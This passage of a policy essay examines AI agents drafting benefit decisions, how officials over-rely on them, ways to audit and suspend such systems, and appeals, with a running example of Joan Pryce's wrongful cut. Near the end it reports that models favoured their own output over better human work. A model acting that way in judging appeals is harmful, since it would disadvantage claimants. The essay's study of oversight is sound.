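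A recent experiment comes closer to benefits work. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits that help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules; 31 worked alone and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers planted wrong suggestions so that the chatbot's accuracy varied between caseworkers, from 53% to 100%. Those working alone got 49% of the answers right. Those with the most accurate chatbots got 76%, and even the least accurate chatbots raised the average to 57%.

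The gain came from the correct suggestions. On questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without help and about 20% with the wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds, which means many caseworkers abandoned answers they would otherwise have gotten right. Caseworkers also ignored correct suggestions, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when all the chatbot's suggestions were correct. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04).

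These caseworkers advise applicants rather than decide claims. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, so they could check the chatbot's answer only against their own knowledge. Shah was in roughly the same position when she read the summary.

The way a system presents its advice also affects whether people accept its mistakes. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes a test with 61 community health workers, who accepted more than half of a neutral chatbot's wrong answers to fairly clear questions. They accepted 90% of the wrong answers when the chatbot acted like a friend, and 9% when it presented itself as the health department's. The sample is too small for precise rates, but the gap is so wide that an authority should probably test the wording of its screens as well as its model.

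### When people catch the mistakes

Other experiments found that people and software did better together. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied rulings that an American court makes in favor of a debt collector when the alleged debtor doesn't respond. Nobody argues the other side, so the court's check is often the only protection. Staff at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average 55 pages. The researchers re-examined 92 requests that the court had granted without AI, and found six with defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over.

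The researchers then gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. Some students worked alone, and others used an assistant built on a language model. With each recommendation, the assistant quoted the passages behind it and linked them to the original page. Students who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They accepted some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have caught, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

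Much of the difference is probably due to the students being able to check a recommendation against the file, which the Los Angeles caseworkers could not do. But quotations make a misreading easier to spot than an omission. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that language models could not correctly pick out which child-welfare case notes were relevant to a family's goals, especially in complex cases. Newer models may do better, but an official who sees only the passages a model selected can't tell what it left out.

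The strongest evidence in favour of human judgement comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial of real decisions in an American child protection agency, with 4,681 observations. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk that a child would enter foster care. Among children whose cases came with the score, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

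The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that having the score let them concentrate on what it left out, such as a recent change in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They calculated this rather than testing it, because the agency could not lawfully let the algorithm decide. The tool also gave the teams a number to consider rather than a finished decision to sign. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a similar tool in Pennsylvania, and Green acknowledges that staff there overrode many of the tool's errors.

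### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" involvement. Green argues that such policies can do harm, in four steps:

1. Governments permit algorithms that would otherwise seem too risky, on the condition that a human oversees them.
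2. People cannot reliably provide that oversight. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and neither training nor explanations cure this.
3. The condition therefore leaves most of the algorithm's errors and biases in place.
4. The condition still reassures the public, and it lets agency leaders and suppliers blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

The first step describes Europe's rules on "solely" automated decisions well, because those rules don't apply when an official is sufficiently involved. But a government can adopt a bad system without the reassurance of an official's involvement, as Michigan did when it let a computer make fraud findings alone.

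The second step was stronger when Green wrote than it is now. Much of the evidence then concerned predictions, such as whether a defendant would commit another crime, which a judge cannot check when making the decision. By contrast, an official can check whether Joan lent her sister money. Green points out that judging a prediction is harder than making one, but Worledge and colleagues found that checking a quoted passage is quicker than searching 55 pages for it. The third step therefore holds for some arrangements but not others, and an authority can only find out which kind it has by testing.

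Green illustrates the fourth step with a wrongful arrest in Detroit. Police had relied on a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Australia's aged care department likewise called its delegates a check and balance, although they could not change a result. These cases show that leaders use human oversight as a defence, but we don't know how many bad systems they would have abandoned without that defence.

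Green adds that even perfect oversight would not make a system with an unjust purpose just. For example, an official who carefully checked each demand against the Dutch all-or-nothing rule would still have confirmed the demand.

Green would keep humans involved but require agencies to justify each system in writing before they use it. Agencies would have to show through experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff concerned, that people can oversee the system and make better decisions with it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. Officials would still need to approve individual cases, because a system that passes every test will still get some people's cases wrong.

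### What the official needs

An official who finds a mistake must have the authority to act on it, which the aged care delegates lack. Pasquale notes that British and Australian courts can also overturn a decision if an official relied so heavily on technology that she did not exercise her own discretion. The social workers in the child protection trial were completely free to disagree with the score.

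She also needs time. The research assistants who re-examined the Los Angeles cases took an average of 14 minutes per case, more than three times as long as the court's staff have available. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews earlier studies that found time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance.

The official needs the evidence itself, including documents the agent didn't use and searches that found nothing. She must also know the rules well enough to recognise a mistake. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, warn that reliance on AI can erode an institution's expertise until it can no longer take the work back. Officials should therefore decide some cases from scratch, which keeps them in practice and gives the authority decisions to compare with the agent's drafts.

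Rejecting the AI's proposal must not be harder for the official than approving it. Under Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, a referee who accepts the AI's draft signs it, while one who rejects it has to revise the document, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. The agency needs to learn about faulty drafts, but this process gives a tired referee with 20 cases left an obvious reason to sign.

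The official should have to record why she agreed with a proposal as well as why she disagreed. Reminding her in general terms that she is responsible is unlikely to be enough. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which telling people that the final decision was theirs did not help. A free-text box would not help much either, since a language model could fill it in. The record should name something she could know only by looking, such as the document she opened and what it showed.

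### The question that would have caught Joan's error

Shah could have checked every reference in the draft and still approved the cut. If she had opened the statements for April to June, she would have seen three payments from B. Pryce and no loan, just as the agent had. She needed to ask when Joan would have made the loan if these payments were repaying one. It would have been before the first payment on 1 April, so Shah would have known to look at the earlier statements on file.

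*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports how long checks of this kind took in one American state. Experienced caseworkers spent under 5 minutes per case when they checked only the income in a food stamp claim, and about 7.5 minutes when they checked more. At 5 minutes and an assumed staff cost of £30 an hour, checking Joan's income would cost £2.50, compared with 58p for Shah's 70 seconds.

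If the cut lasted until the next yearly review, Joan would lose 12 × £260 = £3,120. A check will not always succeed, and Chohlas-Wood assumes that it finds the errors in one part of a case half the time. On that assumption, the check is worth its cost if the share of proposed cuts with an error like Joan's is above

2.50 / (0.5 × 3,120) = 0.16%,

or about one in 620. The authority's own accounts would not show this, because when it wrongly cuts Joan's benefit, the £3,120 appears as a saving.

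Shah could also have telephoned Joan. A call takes longer when nobody answers, but it would reveal a loan Joan had made in cash, which no bank statement could show.

### Ways to arrange the approval

An authority can make the official decide before she sees the proposal. Green, who is otherwise sceptical, cites experiments in which a preliminary decision improved how people used an algorithm's advice. However, deciding every case twice would use up most of the time the AI saves, and an official who works from a file the agent assembled will miss what the agent missed. A quicker option is to have her answer only the decisive question first. Shah would see the three payments and have to say what else they might be before she read in the draft that they were income.

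The system could also set out the evidence for and against several answers instead of recommending one. Shah's screen might then have read "Loan: no transfer to B. Pryce since 1 April; earlier months not searched". *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compares this design, called evaluative AI, with conventional explanations in a task where people chose the legal provision that applied to online content. When the AI was wrong, people using the evaluative design chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often. This result comes from a different field of law, but the design directly addresses omissions and adds little work once the log exists.

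Some authorities might instead plant drafts with known errors among the real ones to test whether officials notice. Gosciak and colleagues in effect did this, and their experiment shows that planted errors can measure over-reliance, though it doesn't show that the practice keeps people attentive over months. Authorities that try this should plant the errors in copies of closed cases, so that none reaches a claimant.

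A second official could check every refusal or cut before it takes effect. If each official independently catches half of the errors, together they catch three-quarters, but only half if the second defers to the first. The authority should therefore hide the first official's conclusion from the second. Alternatively, the authority could choose which cases to check. In simulations with federal food stamp data, Chohlas-Wood found that choosing by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI that flags specific discrepancies. No agency has yet confirmed that figure in practice. It depends on several assumptions, including that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file, and the AI still could not flag a job that an applicant never disclosed.

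A system that automatically approves favourable decisions could give officials time for all this. Suppose an authority decides 100,000 claims a year, 80,000 of them favourably, and has three minutes of an official's time for each. If the system grants the 80,000 automatically, officials have 15 minutes for each of the other 20,000. Green's framework also supports mostly automatic decisions where the system is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. None of these experiments tested this arrangement, though. "Favourable" also needs a strict definition, because an award of £340 to someone who is owed £600 is partly a refusal, and an overpayment can become a debt years later. The system should therefore approve only claims it would grant in full, and the authority should not recover an overpayment from someone who told the truth.

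The best combination for housing benefit is probably to approve full awards automatically and show the official the evidence for and against any cut the system proposes. A second official could then review the largest cuts. The authority would still have to test whether this works with its own staff.

### How to recognise a rubber stamp

The most common measure is the *departure rate*, the share of proposals that officials change. A rate near zero looks suspicious, but it is what a careful official would produce if the drafts were nearly always right. A higher rate can be just as misleading. Suppose two officials each receive 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong:

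| | Careful official | Official who changes drafts at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts she changes | 45 | 2 or 3 |
| Right drafts she changes | 5 | 47 or 48 |
| Departure rate | 5% | 5% |

Similarly, caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study reported following about 70% of the chatbot's suggestions, and this share did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Some official guidance treats a decision as automated if humans agree with the system too often, which gives officials a reason to change correct drafts. How often officials depart from the drafts is informative only if someone independently decides a sample of the same cases. The Los Angeles court's approval of all 92 requests was evidence of a problem because the researchers had found six bad requests among them.

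Measuring the time spent on each case identifies only the fastest approvals, such as Shah's. The caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it, although their accuracy differed greatly. The law students were both faster and more accurate with the assistant. If an authority rewards long reviews, its staff may leave files open on the screen for longer without reviewing them more carefully.

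The share of planted errors that an official detects is a more direct measure, but it depends on which errors the authority plants. Officials may learn to spot wrong dates and misspelt names but still miss a search that stopped three months too early. The samples are also small. If an official catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94%, so one round of testing is a poor basis for disciplining her.

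Pasquale discusses the law professor Adam Samaha's idea of "thoughtfulness audits", which would check whether officials considered their cases. Samaha doubts them, partly because a rubber stamp is hard to define and partly because even random audits cost money. An authority can avoid having to define a rubber stamp by auditing outcomes instead of thoughts. It can give a random sample of approved cases, with the drafts removed, to experienced reviewers who are allowed to call claimants and search for missing documents. If the reviewers find errors in 40 of 1,000 approved cuts, the authority knows that the approving officials missed errors in at least those 40 cases, however long they spent on each file.

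## Appeals that can correct one decision and many

When the approving official misses an error, the person affected has to appeal. In South Africa, an authority receives about a million appeals a month over the Social Relief of Distress grant and rejects nearly all of them. The government introduced the grant in May 2020, during the pandemic. It now pays 370 rand (about 23 US dollars) a month to about 8 million adults with little or no income.

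### South Africa's appeals without new evidence

People apply for the grant online, and the South African Social Security Agency checks every month whether they have more than 624 rand coming in. Software looks for their names in government databases, such as those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance. The agency also asks their banks how much money they received. If the two checks conflict, the agency uses the bank's figure.

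In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa ruled both checks unlawful in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). A think tank and the campaign group #PayTheGrants had brought the case. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, since people stay listed after they are no longer active on them. The state expected applicants to keep their own entries up to date, which Twala called absurd because the databases belong to the government. The bank check was unfair because it counted every deposit as income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that a deposit could be a temporary loan or somebody else's money. The agent in Joan Pryce's case made the same kind of mistake when it counted her sister's loan repayments as income.

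A refused applicant had 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal whose members the minister appoints. But under the regulations she "may not submit any evidence or information" that she had not provided when she applied, and the application form did not let her upload extra documents. If her brother had passed 700 rand through her account to pay for a funeral, she could not have sent proof of this at either stage.

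The state conceded that the appeal was too narrow, but argued that a wider one would protect anyone the checks wrongly excluded. Twala deleted the word "not" from the regulation, so that appellants may submit new evidence. However, he did not accept that a wider appeal would make up for bad checks, because poor applicants would wait too long for it. He also ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices, and defined income as money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments.

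Twala's finding that the state used the checks to limit the number of recipients is easier to dispute, because the Treasury said they were meant to prevent fraud and waste. His remedy is also drastic, because it removes both checks and leaves the agency with only the applicant's declaration and a questionnaire. The two organisations had proposed a milder alternative for the bank check, in which the agency would ignore the results until it had fixed the faults. An outdated database entry can't prove that someone has an income, but it gives the agency a fair reason to ask her.

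The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the state's appeal on 25 August 2026. The agency's counsel said that the system handles 15 million people and that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). He added that anyone wrongly excluded could appeal and have their information corrected. Counsel for the other side replied that appellants lose 99% of appeals, which he called a "massive red flag" (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The court had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

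The 99% failure rate of appeals may be weak evidence that the checks are accurate. The agency's counsel also said that the tribunal verifies appeals against information from the databases. If the tribunal relies on the same entry as the agency, it will usually reach the same answer whether the entry is right or wrong. The Citizen reported a similar result in 2024, when the department said it had approved about 2% of roughly 10 million appeals, though its own count of 112,000 approvals is nearer 1%. The director of appeals said most appellants now realised that "even appealing may not yield positive results".

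### What the appeal body must be able to do

Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people are more likely to accept AI-backed decisions if they can get an impartial second look. That requires published timelines, access for reviewers, and remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". The South African tribunal shows why all three matter.

The members of an independent appeal body come from outside the agency and the department, but this does little good if they rely on the government's data. The body also needs its own way of finding facts, such as telephoning the appellant, and a budget that the authority does not control. This makes it slower and more expensive than internal review, which can correct many decisions by itself. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (2025) overturned 2,281 benefit decisions internally in the year to June 2025, while the committees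 that heard the remaining cases changed 294. It therefore makes sense for the authority to reconsider first, within a short deadline. If it doesn't give the person everything she asked for, it should pass her case to the independent body without making her apply again.

New evidence matters most when software made the first decision, because the appeal may be the first time anyone asks the person what happened. But if the tribunal accepts new evidence, some people will submit documents late that they could have sent at the start, and the tribunal will then do the authority's work. The tribunal could send such documents to the authority first and give it a week to concede.

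The authority should send the tribunal the full record of every appealed decision, because an appellant won't know to ask about a failed search. The tribunal also needs the power to rerun the agent on the stored file. Few tribunals could afford the technical staff for this, but several could share a team.

If the tribunal can only send a case back, the same agent may make the same proposal under the same instructions. The tribunal should therefore be able to substitute its own decision. This power is at the centre of the dispute over Australia's disability budgets, and it leads to some inconsistency between tribunal members. Even with it, a tribunal normally can't set aside a regulation. South Africa's tribunal, for example, had to apply the ban on new evidence until a court struck it down. A tribunal that doubts whether a rule is lawful should be able to refer the question to a court, and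 the appellant should receive interim payments while she waits.

South African appellants may wait 90 days for a text message with the outcome of their appeal, although the agency reassesses the grant every month. A deadline for the ruling would help only if missing it had a consequence. For example, the authority could be required to pay the disputed amount until the tribunal rules. Some of that money would go to people who later lose their appeals, and the tribunal might rush its rulings. A deadline also can't make up for a large number of bad decisions. With a million appeals a month, a tribunal with 1,000 full-time members would have less than ten minutes for each appeal.

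Suspensive effect, or pausing a decision during an appeal, is the most expensive of these protections for the authority. Suppose 100 people appeal against cuts of £260 a month, as in Joan's case, each appeal takes three months, and half succeed. If the authority keeps paying in full, it overpays the 50 people who lose by 50 × £780 = £39,000. If it recovers 60% of that, it loses £15,600. If it makes the cuts immediately, the 50 people who win go without £39,000 in total during their appeals, and repaying them later won't reverse an eviction. Suspending the cuts therefore costs the authority £312 for each person it protects from a wrongful cut.

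That trade-off is worth accepting for housing benefit. Some people will appeal only to delay a cut, so the tribunal should be able to lift the suspension when an appeal has no arguable basis. An authority that has to keep paying also has a reason to want appeals heard quickly. Suspension can't help a first-time applicant, because she has no existing payment to continue, so she may need an interim payment. In South Africa, an appeal ordinarily suspends the court order it challenges, so the state has been able to keep using its checks since January 2025, while an applicant it refuses gets nothing during her own appeal.

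### Who must prove what the machine inferred

An authority that cuts a benefit is claiming that something about the person's circumstances has changed, or that it misjudged them before. It should have to prove that claim, and a machine's inference may be weaker proof than it looks. Suppose an AI agent checks 10,000 claimants, of whom 2% have income they did not declare. It flags 90% of those 200 people and wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,800. It has classified 97% of claimants correctly. But it has flagged 180 people rightly and 294 wrongly, so a flag is right only 38% of the time. In general, the chance that a flag is right is

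*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the share of claimants with undeclared income, *s* is the share of them whom the agent flags and *f* is the share of everyone else whom it flags. Civil courts and tribunals usually ask whether a fact is more likely than not. On these figures, a flag alone would fail that test, and the authority would need further evidence.

The authority shouldn't bear the whole burden of proof, because it can't prove that Joan never lent her sister money, and she knows far more about the loan than it does. A fair rule would first require the authority to produce its evidence, here the three payments of £400. Joan would then have to explain them and supply any documents within her reach. If the tribunal still could not decide which account was more likely, the authority would lose. Some people would keep benefits by lying about cash loans. That is acceptable for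 a reduction in benefit, where the alternative is to take money from honest people who kept no receipts. A fraud penalty should require stronger proof, including proof of intent.

People applying for a benefit normally have to show that they qualify. But an applicant for the South African grant has to show that she has almost no income, and few documents can prove that. Her own declaration should be enough unless the authority has reliable evidence against it. Twala's reasoning about the databases supports making the authority show that its entry is current, because the authority maintains the database and the applicant can't inspect it.

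The burden of proof can also give authorities a reason to keep good records. If part of the log is missing, the tribunal should assume that the missing part would have helped the appellant. An authority will then sometimes lose a sound case because of a technical fault, but without this rule it could gain from keeping poor records.

### Who appeals and who gives up

Appeal rates vary widely. About one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal, and roughly 1% of Australian aged care assessments led to a request for review. In South Africa, about 6.5 million of the 15 million people on the system do not receive the grant, so a million appeals a month is about one for every six or seven people without it. Some are probably repeat appeals, since the agency decides afresh each month. The form is free and can be filled in on a phone, which helps to explain the high rate, but an easy form is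 of little use if the appeal is almost impossible to win. The figures also exclude people who never managed to apply. At the hearing in August, one judge asked about people "without the means to even buy a cellphone".

Many people who start an appeal don't finish it. In New Zealand, people withdrew 2,987 requests for review, or about 42% of those resolved. The ministry or a committee changed the decision in 2,575 of the other 3,997 cases, or 64%, which is close to the 59% for Australian aged care. The committees upheld 83% of the decisions that reached them, but by then the ministry had already corrected many of its mistakes, so an authority that published only the committees' figure would seem far more accurate than it was.

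These numbers don't show why people give up. Karusala and colleagues (2024) examined the reasons in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, a qualitative study of people seeking land titles in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. They found that people faced serious barriers to contesting decisions and that intermediaries, such as charity workers and lawyers, helped them through the process. The paper compares this help to "accompaniment" in global health, staying with someone for as long as she needs support. It concludes that systems which use algorithms should do more to prevent wrongful refusals themselves. The study can't show how common each barrier is, but it suggests that a clearer letter won't be enough for people who need somebody to go with them to an office.

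### Seventy corrections and 2,730 errors

Individual appeals can correct little. Suppose, for example, that an AI system proposes 100,000 decisions a year and every error disadvantages the claimant.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong proposals (4% of 100,000) | 4,000 |
| Errors that officials catch (30%) | 1,200 |
| Wrong decisions that take effect | 2,800 |
| People with wrong decisions who appeal (5%) | 140 |
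| Appeals that succeed (half) | 70 |
| Decisions that stay wrong | 2,730 |

If *N* is the number of proposals, *e* the share that is wrong, *c* the share of errors that officials catch, *a* the share of people with wrong decisions who appeal and *w* the share of those appeals that succeed, the number left wrong is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *aw*).

Here *aw* is only 2.5%. A perfect tribunal that upheld all 140 appeals would still leave 2,660 decisions wrong. If four times as many people appealed and half of them won, 2,520 would stay wrong. If officials caught 40% of the errors instead of 30%, 2,340 would stay wrong, a bigger improvement than either change to appeals. An authority should therefore not spend on appeals at the expense of good checks beforehand.

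Appeals are much better at revealing a fault that many people share. If one fault affects *k* people, the chance that at least one of them wins an appeal is 1 − (1 − *aw*)ᵏ, assuming the appeals are independent. That chance is 40% for 20 people and 92% for 100. The tribunal also has to identify the cause. If it finds only that Joan made a loan, nobody learns that the agent searches just three months of statements. If it has the log and traces the error to the agent's instructions, her case can help everyone else those instructions affected.

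### Correcting the people who did not appeal

The tribunal should publish its rulings, without names, and state which version of the instructions or model caused the error. Advisers could then cite them, which they could not do with the unpublished Robodebt rulings. Publishing takes staff time and carries a small risk of identifying someone, so the tribunal could publish only rulings that reveal a new cause. The authority should also have a fixed period, perhaps 28 days, either to appeal against such a ruling or to apply it to everyone affected, so that it cannot accept a loss in one case and keep making the same error in others.

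A public register should list the outcomes for each system and the reasons for errors. The outcomes should include proposals that officials changed, appeals that people withdrew and cases the authority settled before a hearing. Northern Ireland has something similar for benefits decided without AI. Its tribunal president reports on the standard of the original decisions, and the Department for Communities publishes the reports. The most common reason for a wrong decision was that an inadequate investigation had left the official with too little evidence. An authority could act on that finding, but it could not learn what to fix from a success rate alone. A register of appeals covers only people who appealed, so the authority should add the results of its audits of randomly chosen decisions.

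Those audits can also determine when the authority has to suspend the system. Suppose independent reviewers re-examine 500 randomly chosen decisions every quarter, and 25 errors trigger a suspension. At the example's 2.8% error rate, they would expect to find 14 errors, and would reach 25 by chance in less than 1% of quarters. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 8%, they would expect 40 and would almost certainly reach the limit. The success rate of appeals would be a poor trigger, because in South Africa it is so low that it would never set off a suspension, and elsewhere it depends on who chooses to appeal. But the audit sample is too small to detect a fault that affects only a few people, so a tribunal ruling that an instruction is defective should also suspend the use of that instruction.

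A suspension is practical only if the authority can work without the system. The South African agency's counsel told the appeal court that payments would stop if the court changed the verification method, because the agency would have to redesign the programme. An authority should therefore have a fallback before it launches a system. It could suspend only refusals and cuts, keep making payments and have officials decide the most urgent cases by hand. The authority would have to pay for spare staff even in years when nothing goes wrong.

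Finally, the authority should reopen every similar case without waiting for applications. It can search its records by version number, whereas most people affected don't know that anyone else won. Critics may object that reopening cases is expensive and that a government can't plan its budget if old decisions never become settled. Reopening could therefore be limited to decisions made within a set number of years, as long as the authority keeps its logs for that long.

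Some faults will never produce a successful appeal, so organisations should be able to challenge a system on behalf of the people it affects, as happened in South Africa. *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* (Fraser and Stardust, 2025) argues that new regulation of automated decisions faces political resistance in Australia, so effective governance there will have to rely at least partly on enforcing existing laws.

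### Joan's appeal and 780 others

Joan objects on 20 July 2026 and gives the date of the loan to her sister. Her objection suspends the cut, so on 1 August she still receives £600. An official opens the January statement, finds the transfer of £2,400 and withdraws the decision. In an ordinary system the case would end there, much as Madeleine Masterton's challenge to Robodebt did. Joan would have her money, but the agent would go on searching only three months of statements.

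Under the proposed rules, the authority has to enter the cause in the register as "instructions version 12, search period too short". It also has to send the entry to the tribunal, which can rule on the instruction even though Joan no longer needs a decision. The tribunal finds that a three-month search can't support the statement that there was no loan. The authority stops using the agent to count payments from relatives and friends as income, but keeps the rest of the system running.

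Suppose 800 of the year's 2,800 wrong decisions have this cause. On the same figures as before, 40 of those people appeal and 20 win, which leaves 780 wrong decisions in place. The authority searches its logs for cuts made under version 12 in which the agent counted money from a private person and looked for a loan only within three months. Leaving out those already corrected, it finds 1,880, including the 780 wrong ones. Checking them at £2.50 each costs £4,700, while the 780 people are together losing £202,800 a month.

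Where an earlier statement shows a loan, the authority restores the benefit and pays the arrears. It writes to the others with one question: "Was this person repaying money you had lent?" If these steps identify all 780, wrong decisions fall from 2,730 to 1,950, but some people won't reply and others will have moved. The authority should calculate each person's actual loss, since the flat payments in the Dutch redress scheme went to many parents who were not victims. It should also promise not to reduce anyone's benefit as a result of the review, because otherwise people would have reason to fear a neighbour's successful appeal.

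### AI on both sides of an appeal

An AI assistant could help people like Joan well before a tribunal becomes involved. It could read the notice, compare the search dates with her bank statements, ask whether she had lent B. Pryce money before April, and then draft an objection of a few sentences. This could lead someone who can't pay an adviser to appeal rather than give up. It would do less for the people Karusala and colleagues studied, who often need a person to accompany them, or for anyone without a phone.

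Cheap AI help with appeals also brings in more weak ones. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 decisions go against the claimant, of which 2,800 are wrong and 17,200 are right. Without AI, claimants appeal 5% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the right ones, which makes 312 appeals. With AI, they appeal 25% and 15%, which makes 3,280. The share of appeals that concern a wrong decision falls from 45% to 21%. If half of the justified appeals succeed in both cases, the tribunal corrects 350 decisions instead of 70. But if its budget stays the same, people may wait years for those corrections.

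Asking for facts instead of arguments is a better response to AI-written appeals than banning them. A ban would mainly hurt people who write badly, and tribunals could not reliably detect violations. If the appeal form has fields for the disputed finding, what really happened and the document that shows it, a tribunal can read it in minutes, however long a letter an AI assistant could have written. The appellant should confirm each fact herself, because a language model may invent one that suits her case.

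Tribunals will be tempted to use AI to handle the extra work. The reviewing model could repeat the first model's mistake if it reads only the same three bank statements, so it should start from the whole file and the appellant's objection, without seeing the authority's draft.

A model may also favour machine-written text. The research group Epoch AI gave recent models tasks drawn from its own work, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. The result may not carry over to benefit appeals, which are a different kind of task. But the same preference could harm claimants if a model compared the authority's reasons, which it had written itself, with a claimant's handwritten letter. A tribunal could test for this on closed cases by giving the model each letter twice, once in the claimant's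 words and once rewritten by AI with the same facts. If claimants win more often with the rewritten letters, the tribunal should not let the model assess arguments.

Even a model that passed this test should not reject an appeal by itself, because a human may not yet have looked at the appellant's case. It could safely find documents for the tribunal, or recommend allowing an appeal when a bank statement shows that the appellant is right. It could also group appeals by cause. If a quarter of the people with Joan's problem appealed, about 200 of the 3,280 appeals would concern the three-month search. A model could identify these from the logs, and the tribunal could hear one first and apply the ruling to the rest.
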